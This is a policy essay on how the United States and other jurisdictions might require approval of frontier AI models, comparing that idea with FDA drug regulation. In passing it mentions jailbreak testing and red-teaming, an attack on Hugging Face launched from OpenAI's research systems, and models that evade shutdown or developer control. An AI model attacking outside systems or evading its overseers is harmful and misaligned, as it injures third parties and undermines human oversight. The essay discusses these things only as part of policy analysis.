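The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its license requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. DW cites a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave such commitments as the reason. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought so highly of the old safeguards, the commitments may have mattered more than the new classifier.

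### The restriction of GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6 before launch, and the administration asked it to start with a small group. On June 26, the company released the three GPT-5.6 models, the most capable of which was Sol, to partners whose names it had shared with officials. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes a process in which OpenAI submitted names and the government gave feedback. According to The Next Web (2026), no American company had previously launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list, and the June order didn't provide for one.

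Neither side cited a law that required OpenAI to comply, and the company called its participation voluntary. But OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models offline, so it had reason to think refusing would have serious consequences.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the company's own tests. Sol found flaws in the browsers Chromium and Firefox, along with some building blocks of an attack, but didn't produce a complete working exploit by itself, so OpenAI placed it below the Critical level. The company also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The announcement mentions no test by the government.

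During the preview, OpenAI planned to add customers, have human testers keep attacking its safeguards for two weeks, and find out how often the safeguards blocked legitimate work. It released the models to the public on July 9, after 13 days. Neither OpenAI nor the government appears to have published what officials wanted to learn from the preview or which result allowed it to end.

Vetting OpenAI's customers could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face a few days later, which came from the company's own research systems.

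### Licensing or toothless review?

The administration's position, as stated in the order, was that reviews were voluntary and there was no licensing. But Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had worked on the administration's AI strategy, called the result "de facto involuntary licensing" in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. He considered the government's security concerns legitimate, but objected that nobody, including the officials in charge, knew what a company had to do to win approval.

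Ball predicted that until a safety standard existed, the government would say "no" to every request for a public release. This was too pessimistic, since both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were available to the public by July 9, before the agencies had finished their framework. But neither case gave the next applicant much guidance on what to do.

Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londoño (2026) made a similar case in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*. He called the process "a licensing system in disguise" and possibly worse than an FDA for AI, which he also opposes, because the FDA at least has to decide on technical grounds and follow an established procedure. He also concluded that companies that avoid the supposedly voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The Fable case is weak evidence for that, because Anthropic had worked with government testers before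 the launch. It suggests that a company could cooperate with the tests and still lose access to its market.

Other critics thought the government was doing too little. In May, Hatheway (2026) argued in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a review "without consequence" is not meaningful oversight, and that a group designed with the companies under review could not be independent. In June, the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) took a middle position, describing the order as "voluntary in form" but noting that it set up substantial new institutions for evaluating models before release.

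These criticisms are compatible because they concern different powers. The order arranged tests but gave nobody a veto, while export control law gave the Commerce Department something close to a veto without requiring any particular tests. Approval regulation needs both tests and a veto, with the decision based on the test results. In the Fable case, the government acted on a report from another company, three days after a launch that government testers had helped prepare. That was closer to an emergency recall than to an approval decision. The GPT-5.6 preview looked more like an approval step, though it was based on a request rather than a legal requirement.

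### From August to December

The agencies had until August 1 to finish the framework. Three days earlier, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed the open questions, including how a review would work, which models it would cover and whether it would really be voluntary.

The administration met the deadline but kept the framework's text secret. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the administration previewed the framework to selected technology companies in August and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. In early September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked Trump to release it, writing in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that it "must be public". It was still secret on September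 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and the White House does not appear to have published it since.

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press' "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development", the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, as NDTV Profit reported. It adds no mandatory check before release, since a company that breaks its promises can still release a model.

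The accord also left the government's powers undefined. In October, the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* pointed out that no agency was clearly responsible for checking whether companies kept their commitments, and that no threshold defined a breach. Emil Michael, the vice chair of a new White House task force on "super intelligence", had said that the government would probably use export controls again against a company that did not "cooperate".

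The administration does not appear to have published a decision under the framework for any later model, including GPT-6 Astra. *United States*, Tam's late-November summary of US rules, still describes both the framework and the accord as voluntary. Several bipartisan bills would require evaluations before release, but none had become law.

### Compared with a designed system

A staged approval system would also have kept some models off the market for a time. The table compares what such a system could give developers with what they got in 2026.

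| | Designed system | United States in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Published thresholds and requirements, with secret test questions | A classified benchmark and an unpublished framework |
| Deadlines | A date for each decision, and a rule for when the agency misses it | A 30-day limit on early access, but no known deadline for ending a restriction |
| Staff | Specialists who repeat some of the developer's tests and advise on the decision | Some expert testers, but no clear link between their findings and the decisions |
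| Reasons | Written findings for the developer and a public summary | A letter to Anthropic without details, and little explanation of the GPT-5.6 request |
| Appeal | An independent panel or a court | Private negotiation |

Keeping the criteria secret was a fault of this version. Any regulator has good reason to hide its test questions, because developers could train their models on them, but it doesn't need to hide the level at which restrictions begin or what a developer must do to have them lifted. Showing the rules only to selected companies also adds to the advantage large developers already have under any approval system.

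Any approval system causes delays, and these were short by the FDA's standards. If a model's benefits accumulate evenly over 12 months, 18 days offline loses about 5 percent of them. The developer may lose a larger share of its income, because, as Ball points out, companies recover much of a model's training cost in the first few months, before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, 18 days is 15 percent of it. The Fable suspension was also unusually disruptive because it came after launch and took effect immediately. A designed system would sometimes need to suspend a released model immediately too, but customer fallbacks and narrower restrictions could limit the disruption.

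Some of the staffing problems came from the administration's own decisions. According to Hyperdimensional, the administration hired a head of CAISI who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, then fired them within days. CAISI's other staff were reportedly told not to work for much of the spring. CSIS also criticized the order for giving the White House chief of staff a role in designating covered models, which it took as a sign that politics might come before expertise. Yet any AI regulator would have trouble finding staff. Hatheway notes that nearly 70 percent of people with new AI doctorates go straight into the private sector, where salaries are higher than universities can offer. The government probably can't match those salaries either.

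The government could also have given better reasons without a new law. Publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers, but Anthropic needed the details to fix the problem. When the FDA withholds approval, it tells the company what is wrong with its application. Lutnick gave a public explanation only after the controls were gone. He said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026), which is not a standard another developer could use.

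Like many executive orders, the June order creates no rights that a company can enforce in court. The Cato Institute adds that a company can't effectively challenge a decision when it doesn't know the reasons. Under a draft bill that Anthropic took to Congress in the fall, the Commerce Department would ask a federal judge to stop a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

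A right to go to court would not remove all of the government's leverage, because a model may be out of date before a judge rules, and a developer could still prefer to accept the regulator's terms. Any approval system for products with such short lives would have this problem unless the court could decide within days.

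## Who would hold the power to refuse, and how it would be enforced

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export control law to force two Claude models offline. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of the law unprecedented because it targeted the mere use of a model. Legislators who want a formal system must decide who may refuse a model, at which gate and on what grounds, and what happens if the official in charge does nothing. Approval regulation requires the developer to wait for approval, whereas most of the American proposals let it go ahead until someone stops it.

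### What the companies propose

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails safety tests, as the Federal Aviation Administration can with an unsafe aircraft. He would limit this power to the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three.

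The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay is more tentative. It lists four grounds on which an agency might act: missing reports, an evaluator who is unqualified or has a conflict of interest, an evaluator who had too little time or access, or a finding that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. One option would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of the risk. That would guard against political favoritism but make the outcome depend heavily on the outside evaluator. If five evaluators each had an independent 30 percent chance of clearing a dangerous model, a developer that could try all five would have an 83 percent chance of finding at least one to clear it. Anthropic suggests assigning evaluators at random in high-stakes cases.

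By October, Anthropic had proposed a narrower power. Under its draft bill, only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would need a court order based on an imminent risk of disaster. According to CNA, the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. A judge is harder to pressure than an agency head, but the standard is very demanding. In the earlier example, where a catastrophe would do 1,000 times as much harm as the model does good, a regulator should refuse any model with more than a 0.1 percent chance of causing one, but Commerce would struggle to persuade a judge that even a 1 percent chance was "imminent".

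Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that supervises American stockbrokers under a federal agency. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposed in July that developers first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market. This second phase would be approval regulation, and it would cover foreign and downloadable models too. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts Hassabis's proposal with Amodei's plan, in which the government could block releases from the start.

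Money from the industry would help the body hire experts, but it would also create a conflict of interest. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares this with the period before the 2008 crisis, when issuers paid credit-rating agencies to rate their securities. It recommends that AI companies not fund the writing of safety standards, though they could pay for shared testing equipment. It also warns that a body with early access to every frontier model would be a prime target for spies.

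Hassabis doesn't describe an appeals process. One model is FINRA's own system, in which a broker can appeal within the organization, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and finally to a federal court. That process would need strict deadlines to be useful to an AI developer.

OpenAI's proposal gives an outside evaluator no power to block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

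### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which representatives from both parties introduced in the summer, relies on emergency orders. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the largest developers would have to hire government-licensed verifiers with continuous access to their records. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The process would then run as follows:

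1. The Secretary makes a preliminary finding and, if time allows, gives the developer a chance to fix the problem.
2. A provisional order suspends or restricts the model for up to 45 days. It can cover development and internal use as well as release.
3. A final order needs a full written finding and lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding.
4. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to the federal courts in Washington.

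Each order must state its reasons and what the developer has to do to get it lifted. Anthropic received neither in writing in June. The bill would also be the only way federal officials could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, though an administration might still try to use export controls by citing a different reason.

The verifiers would judge developers by a standard much like the FDA's: whether the safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. But the Secretary's emergency power begins only when a risk is imminent, so a developer could keep selling a model even after a verifier concluded that its risks outweigh its benefits. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI nevertheless considers Anthropic's draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports. Under the draft, Commerce would have to convince a judge before it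 could stop a model, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary could stop the model first and defend the order afterwards.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) described the talks in September, when the senators had published no text. That month, opponents blocked another bill, which would have created an AI Safety Board with 45 days of access to models.

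The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538) would require the first approval before training. Wilkins's *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (2026) reports that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits for work on "advanced" AI, and that its secretary would decide what counts as advanced. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) adds that development of advanced AI would pause until the regulator existed. Superintelligence could not be approved at all. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to accelerate AI research, to enter secured systems without authorization and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. Existing models already have some of these abilities to a degree, so the department would soon have to decide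 where the ban begins.

Representative Pramila Jayapal would license the companies as well as the models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate, while smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority. Companies would also have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities before release. Her framework also includes rules on union representation, board seats and data center ownership, which would give opponents many more reasons to vote against it.

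The table separates rules that require permission from powers to stop a model and from duties to test.

| Power | Proposal | Who decides, and when | Standard | Appeal | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission first | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | New department, before training | Set by the department; superintelligence banned | Ordinary court review, by default | Introduced in September, not passed |
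| Permission first | Jayapal's charters | Federal officials, before release | Safety shown in government tests | Ordinary court review, by default | Framework only |
| Permission first, after a voluntary phase | Hassabis's standards body | The body, before US deployment | Passing its tests | None described | Proposal |
| Power to stop | Amodei's agency | Agency, before or after release | Unacceptable risk in four areas | Fast court review | Proposal |
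| Power to stop | Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks | Government, before release | Unsafe; details unsettled | Federal court | No agreed bill |
| Power to stop | FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce, at any time | Imminent catastrophic risk | Hearing, then court | In a House committee; under revision |
| Power to stop | Anthropic's draft bill | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent risk from three sources | A judge decides from the start | Private draft |
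| Duty to test | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Energy Department runs the tests | Participation | Ordinary court review, by default | In a Senate committee since September 2025 |
| Duty to test | OpenAI's proposal | Outside evaluator reports | No power to block | Not needed | Proposal |

Bills that haven't passed expire when this Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without her Republican co-author. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than its own rules. The original would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, outside checks and incident reports for catastrophic risk.

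Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. President Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back. If every member voted, overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so supporters would need up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in early December on what a final bill should include. States are unlikely to create an approval system instead. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills failed, while those close to existing industry practice became law.

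### The law in Europe and China

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met or will meet the compute threshold. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model and ask the developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

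These are strong powers, but the developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to launch. The Commission has to find the problem, and a model could reach millions of Europeans in the meantime.

China comes closer to prior approval. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment and registration for public services that could influence opinion or mobilize people, which in practice includes most chatbots. A company that only develops a model or uses it internally is exempt, so the requirements apply just before general deployment.

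The assessment mainly covers content, including political content. Under a 2024 technical standard, reviewers sample at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. This can reveal whether a chatbot routinely gives answers that officials dislike, but it is very unlikely to catch a dangerous answer that appears once in a million sessions. China shows that a government can make developers register before launch without closing down its AI industry, though its system has not had to do the most difficult task, which is detecting these rare failures.

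### Finding a large training run

A rule that requires permission to train is useless if officials can't find the people who train without it. Large runs are detectable because they need many chips in use for a long time. If a run needs C operations, and each chip can perform F operations per second but achieves only a share u of that over t seconds, then

number of chips = C / (F × u × t).

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40 percent of that speed, finishing a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes about 32,000 chips. If each uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, the site draws about 45 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes.

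A regulator could look for such a run in four steps:

1. *Chips.* Manufacturers report who buys large quantities, and buyers report resales.
2. *Data centers.* Owners register sites above a certain size. Officials compare the register with chip sales and electricity use to find sites that are missing.
3. *Cloud providers.* Companies that rent out computing power check their customers' identities and report very large jobs. They need to report smaller ones too, because a customer could divide a run of 10²⁶ operations among ten providers, each of which would see only 10²⁵.
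4. *Inspection.* Inspectors compare a site's records with the approved training plan. If a developer declared a run half as large as the electricity bill suggests, it has to explain what the chips did for the rest of the time.

Electricity use shows that chips were busy, but not whether they were training a new model or answering customers' questions. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to distinguish, because the model spends much of its training producing answers. Inspectors would therefore need the computers' logs. The superintelligence bill would give the new department complete access to developers' digital and physical infrastructure, including data centers.

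Tracking chips is difficult even with existing export controls. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, the Justice Department has charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips to China. At $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be about 62,500 chips, almost enough for two such runs at once. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–0 for the Chip Security Act, which aims to keep chips from China and other adversaries. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia will now require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. In November the Commerce Department addressed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries.

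### Penalties and whistleblowers

Fixed fines may be too small to deter the largest companies. The FRONTIER Act would fine a developer up to $10 million a day for each violation of an emergency order. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so one such fine would take about 7 percent of its daily revenue. The maximum EU fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion, which the American fine for one violation would reach after 150 days. Anthropic's framework would also increase penalties with worldwide revenue and repeated violations. Under the FRONTIER Act, the threat of prosecution for willful violations probably matters more than the fine.

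Hidden violations need larger penalties. A fine F deters a company that cares only about money if

q × F > G,

where q is the chance of getting caught and G is what the company gains. If secret use of a model is worth $1 billion and the chance of detection is 10 percent, the fine has to exceed $10 billion. Few legislators would set fines that high, so some proposals threaten individuals. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* lists up to 20 years in prison, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Jayapal would make executives certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury.

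Raising the chance of detection is usually better than raising the fine, and employees who report violations are a cheap way to do it. If 50 people know about a secret project and each has an independent 3 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 78 percent. The real chance may be lower, because colleagues influence one another and a company can tell fewer people. Anthropic's framework would require anonymous channels for complaints, forbid retaliation and ban contracts that stop employees from going to the authorities. Prison terms can discourage employees who took part from coming forward, so immunity for the first person to report would help.

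### What enforcement would still miss

*Falling chip requirements.* If better algorithms cut the computing needed for training threefold each year, as assumed earlier, the 32,000-chip run would need about 3,600 chips after two years. A regulator could lower its threshold, but it would then have to watch many more data centers, most of them doing harmless work. Chip monitoring makes the most dangerous projects easy to see for a few years, but it becomes less useful for each ability as developing that ability takes fewer chips.

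Unreported internal use would be hard to detect. A developer with 100,000 chips could run a secret copy of a finished model on a few hundred of them, and the change would be too small to notice in its electricity use. Inspectors could audit access logs, but they would still depend heavily on whistleblowers.

*Open weights.* Officials can forbid American cloud companies to host an unapproved model, but they can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

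Hassabis would apply his tests to frontier models from any country, but TechCentral points out that he doesn't explain how an American body would make Chinese developers take them. A foreign company with paying American customers has a reason to cooperate, but one that gives its weights away has much less to lose, so foreign open models are the largest gap in any national system.

### Would developers move abroad?

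Approval for release depends on where a company sells its product, which is the usual reply to the argument that a national approval system would drive AI development to countries without one. A Swiss drug company needs the FDA's approval to sell in the United States, and moving its laboratories wouldn't change that. Suppose 40 percent of an AI developer's sales are American, its model earns money evenly over 12 months, and approval takes one month. Waiting would cost about 3 percent of total sales, while abandoning the American market would cost 40 percent. When Irish regulators raised privacy concerns about Google's chatbot Bard in 2023, Google still launched it in the EU, nearly four months late.

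This reply works for the release gates. It is much weaker for the gates on training and internal use, because a developer could train abroad without permission and apply for approval only when the model was ready to sell. A model that the developer never planned to sell in the United States would avoid every American gate. The regulator could close part of this gap by refusing to approve any model whose developer had not met equivalent rules during training. The FDA similarly accepts data from foreign clinical trials if the trials were properly run and its inspectors can check them.

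Developers that move also need chips, and the United States could deny advanced chips to countries without comparable rules. Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips among themselves, withhold them from adversaries and coordinate their safety rules. But the United States has not used this power consistently. Lau and colleagues cite licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, although none had shipped by then.

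The history of drug regulation gives some support to both sides. In 1965, three years after Congress required proof that drugs work, the European Economic Community adopted a directive requiring approval before sale, and Europe did not become a permanent haven for drug companies. But thalidomide had injured thousands of European children, so European governments might have acted without the American example. Some medicines, including several beta blockers, also reached patients in Europe years before they reached Americans. An AI developer that moved abroad could gain a decisive lead in much less time, particularly if its new host country had not yet suffered a disaster of its own.

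## Where the comparison with drugs holds and where it fails

Drug approval depends on more than the FDA's legal powers. Carpenter and Ezell identified six conditions that make it possible, and concluded in 2024 that frontier AI might not yet meet them. They didn't think this was permanent, because companies, test methods and laws can all change. The table shows how drugs meet each condition and where frontier AI stands as of late 2026.

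| Condition | How drugs meet it | Frontier AI in late 2026 | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable product | Usually a fixed molecule | Partly met | Slightly worse |
| Identifiable firms | Companies claim patents and register their trials | Mostly met for leading developers | Better |
| Known ways to measure risk | Researchers know most of the likely harms and how to count them | Partly met for hacking, poorly for most other dangers | Better |
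| Visible testing | Hospitals, outside scientists and the FDA all see the trials | Partly met, mostly through voluntary arrangements | Better |
| Visible development | It is hard to sell a secret drug to many patients | Met for large training runs, not for internal use | Mixed |
| Supporting institutions | Doctors, insurers and courts help to enforce the rules | Not met | Slightly better |

The product being approved has become harder to identify because developers release new versions within weeks and sell them with more tools. An approval could name a version and its tools, but it would go out of date much sooner than a drug approval.

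The leading developers were already well known in 2024, but outsiders knew little about how they were organized. Carpenter and Ezell point out that regulation makes firms easier to observe, because a regulated firm sets up a compliance department to keep records and deal with the agency. California and the EU now require large developers to submit reports, and this requirement should have a similar effect. A small company that fine-tunes a downloaded model may have no compliance department, and the regulator may not know the company exists.

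Carpenter and Ezell thought measuring risk was perhaps the greatest obstacle. Medicine has whole subfields that study particular risks, such as heart damage from cancer treatments. By 2026, tests on simulated networks could show which models were better at hacking, but nobody knows how often that ability will lead to a real attack.

Testing has also become more visible through developers' published reports and government testing. But a developer can still run a test on its own servers without telling anyone. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with banking, where regulators see hundreds of figures from each bank every quarter and government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022. AI developers face no oversight on that scale. Drug regulation has a similar gap, since companies leave many important trials unreported.

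Secret development is difficult for drug companies partly because insurers pay only for drugs that are on their lists and come from recognized providers. AI has no equivalent, so a regulator would have to look for large concentrations of chips. That would not reveal a developer's secret use of a finished model.

Supporters of approval can reply that drugs met few of these conditions when Congress began to regulate them. Trial methods developed alongside the rules, and registration made trials visible. That history is a good reason not to wait for perfect conditions, but the process took most of a century and several disasters. Carpenter and Ezell warn that the worst AI risks could be hard for society to recover from, so a regulator can't count on learning from its mistakes.

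### Harm to people who never agreed to it

The patient who takes a drug usually gets both the benefit and the side effects, whereas an AI model can benefit its user while harming other people. Suppose a model is worth $1,000 to a company and has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 billion of damage to others. The average damage is $10,000, ten times the benefit, but the company still gains by using the model unless it expects to pay for the damage.

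Drugs can pose this problem too. Carpenter and Ezell mention biological medicines that could transmit disease, although specialists know many of the warning signs. But the scale is smaller for drugs. According to *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked on clinical trials, the worst harm that drug developers plan for is roughly the smallest that AI experts would call a catastrophe.

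Even in ordinary use, the person an AI system affects is often not the customer. The AI Now Institute gives hiring, insurance and healthcare as examples. When an employer buys a system to assess job applicants, the applicants may not know about it or be able to refuse it. A trial that measured only customer satisfaction would miss the effects on them.

Volunteers in a drug trial learn the risks and agree to take part, and an ethics committee reviews the plan. Vetted users in a limited release can consent too, but the owners of networks that the model might attack can't; Hugging Face, for example, never agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests.

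Medicine has a partial precedent for research without consent. US rules let doctors test some emergency treatments on patients who are too ill to consent, provided the researchers consult the community and announce the study. But the treatment must offer those patients a chance of benefit, which bystanders to an AI trial may not have. A regulator could limit what the model can do to outsiders during the trial and require the developer to insure against harm to them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) suggests involving the public in decisions, possibly through a representative panel or jury, as the FDA involves patient representatives. That would give the public a say, but anyone harmed would still not have consented.

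Drugs also reach patients through a doctor, who decides whether a particular patient should have the drug, and a pharmacist, who supplies it. The AI Now Institute calls doctors and insurers an important second line of defense when the FDA's review is too weak, because they can refuse to recommend a drug or pay for it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would make up for part of the lack of such intermediaries in AI by limiting who may obtain a capability, using the same tests that already determine developers' duties.

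The verification programs for advanced cyber functions come closest to a prescription, but the developers run them and earn money from the customers they accept. Independent licensed professionals could control access to a few dangerous functions, but people would not want to ask them for permission for everyday tasks such as writing an email. Approval for general deployment therefore has to address more of the risk than a drug approval, which leaves the decision about each patient to a doctor.

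### Side effects and deliberate misuse

Clinical trials look mainly for accidental harm. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* points out that drug companies don't design trials to find ways of using a drug against other people. This difference affects how well test results predict later harm, as well as which tests to run. A side effect that occurs in 1 in 1,000 trial patients should occur at roughly the same rate in similar patients later, because no one is trying to cause it. But people who attack AI models adapt, and once one of them publishes a method that works, everyone else's chance of success can rise overnight.

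The essay nevertheless proposes a clinical trial for misuse, in which many independent teams with a given level of skill and money would try to get dangerous help from a model. By the rule of three, ruling out a success rate above 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 teams. At $1 million per team, the trial would cost $3 billion, about 100 times the essay's figure for a large drug trial.

Amateurs are much cheaper to recruit. The security company Lakera created an online game in which players try to trick a chatbot, and they have played more than a million sessions. But the best-funded attackers are the most dangerous, and amateurs playing a game can't imitate them. Even the $3 billion trial would be a poor guide to what happens after a successful team shares its method. A regulator would probably learn more from a few strong teams that build on one another's results, although it would then have to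 rely on judgment instead of a measured rate.

### The missing measure of benefit

The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks for patients with a particular condition. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) describes the task as proving that a medicine works in real patients, at the right dose, with its risks understood well enough to justify its use. The benefit determines how much risk is acceptable, so a dying patient may reasonably take a drug whose risks would be far too high for a vaccine given to healthy people.

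The FDA can also refuse a drug because it doesn't work, without having to show that it is dangerous. That makes sense because a useless drug can keep patients from a better treatment. A useless chatbot mostly wastes money, so an AI regulator has less reason to refuse a model for being useless.

A general model has no single condition to treat, so its benefit has no clear measure. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* objects that models are general-purpose tools, unlike pills, which are designed and tested for a specific use. The AI Now Institute argues instead that without evidence of specific benefits, nobody can tell whether they outweigh the harms, and that profit or growth alone would not be enough of a benefit. But it concedes that the makers of general-purpose systems rarely make claims precise enough to test.

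*Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* recommends narrowing a model's permitted uses until tests can cover them. This would strengthen the evidence but remove much of what makes a general model valuable. Users could also ignore the limits. American doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug for an unlisted use, but they have professional duties to the patient when they do.

An AI regulator therefore needs another basis for accepting risk. There are several candidates:

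- *A fixed limit.* The regulator sets a maximum risk, whatever the benefit. American rules for commercial rocket launches, for example, allow no more than one expected casualty among the public per 10,000 launches. This protects people who haven't consented, but nobody can yet measure whether a model meets such a limit for catastrophes.
- *Comparison with existing models.* The developer shows that its model adds little to the danger from models people already have. This is easier to test, but small increases add up. The FDA accepts many medical devices because they resemble earlier ones, and the Ada Lovelace Institute warns that successive comparisons can drift away from the original approved use. If each of ten generations of models were 20 percent riskier than the last, the tenth would be about six times as risky as the starting point.
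- *Benefit in a named use.* The developer shows that the model helps with a particular task, such as finding flaws in hospital software. This comes closest to the FDA's method, but it covers only the uses that someone has tested.
- *Total benefit against total risk.* The regulator estimates everything the model would do for society and to it. This leaves nothing out in principle, but the estimates are easy to dispute, and large gains for some people can justify serious harm to others.
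- *The best practicable safeguards.* The developer must adopt every safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Britain applies a similar principle to nuclear plants. The regulator doesn't have to measure the model's benefit, but a model with every practicable safeguard could still be too dangerous.

A regulator could apply different standards to different harms. A fixed limit on risk seems right for catastrophes, because the victims haven't consented and a user's gain doesn't compensate them. If the developer can't show that a dangerous function meets the limit, the regulator could block that function or restrict it to vetted users. For harms such as deleted files or bad advice, weighing the benefits of each use against its risks makes more sense. The regulator can also compare a new model with existing ones to see how much refusing approval would achieve,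 provided it doesn't move the baseline with every new release.

### What an AI regulator could still borrow

Much of drug approval would be useful for AI even without a measure of effectiveness. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which interviewed 20 experts, argues for putting the burden of proof on developers because this gives them a reason to explain their technology to the regulator. It would require approval at a point when officials can identify a risk but the risk hasn't yet spread. For general-purpose models, it considers market release the most obvious point, with a second approval for high-risk applications.

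Because nobody can prove that a model will never cause harm, the burden of proof has to be limited to narrower claims that a developer can prove, for instance that its monitoring stopped a certain share of staged attacks.

The AI Now Institute puts more weight on the information that approval produces. It cites the law professor Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until regulation gave companies a reason to find out. The FDA publishes some of the companies' evidence and adds its own analysis, which sometimes contradicts theirs. Publishing similar information about an AI model before millions of people used it would help researchers and customers, even when the regulator made the wrong decision.

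Approval also gives companies a stronger reason to test than fines do, because large technology firms can treat fines as an ordinary expense, as the AI Now Institute observes. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* estimates that 50 to 90 percent of drug development spending goes to safety and quality, compared with a low single-digit percentage at AI companies. The comparison is rough because the drug figure includes failed candidates and trials that also measure benefit, and the AI figure relies on unnamed insiders. Approval would probably narrow the spending gap, but companies would learn to pass whatever tests were required, so safety would improve only if those tests were good.

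The two institutes differ on how to pay for the regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute favors mandatory industry fees, while the AI Now Institute warns that the FDA has to account for its budget to the companies that pay it fees. A levy fixed by law would reduce this problem if the companies had no say in how the agency spent it.

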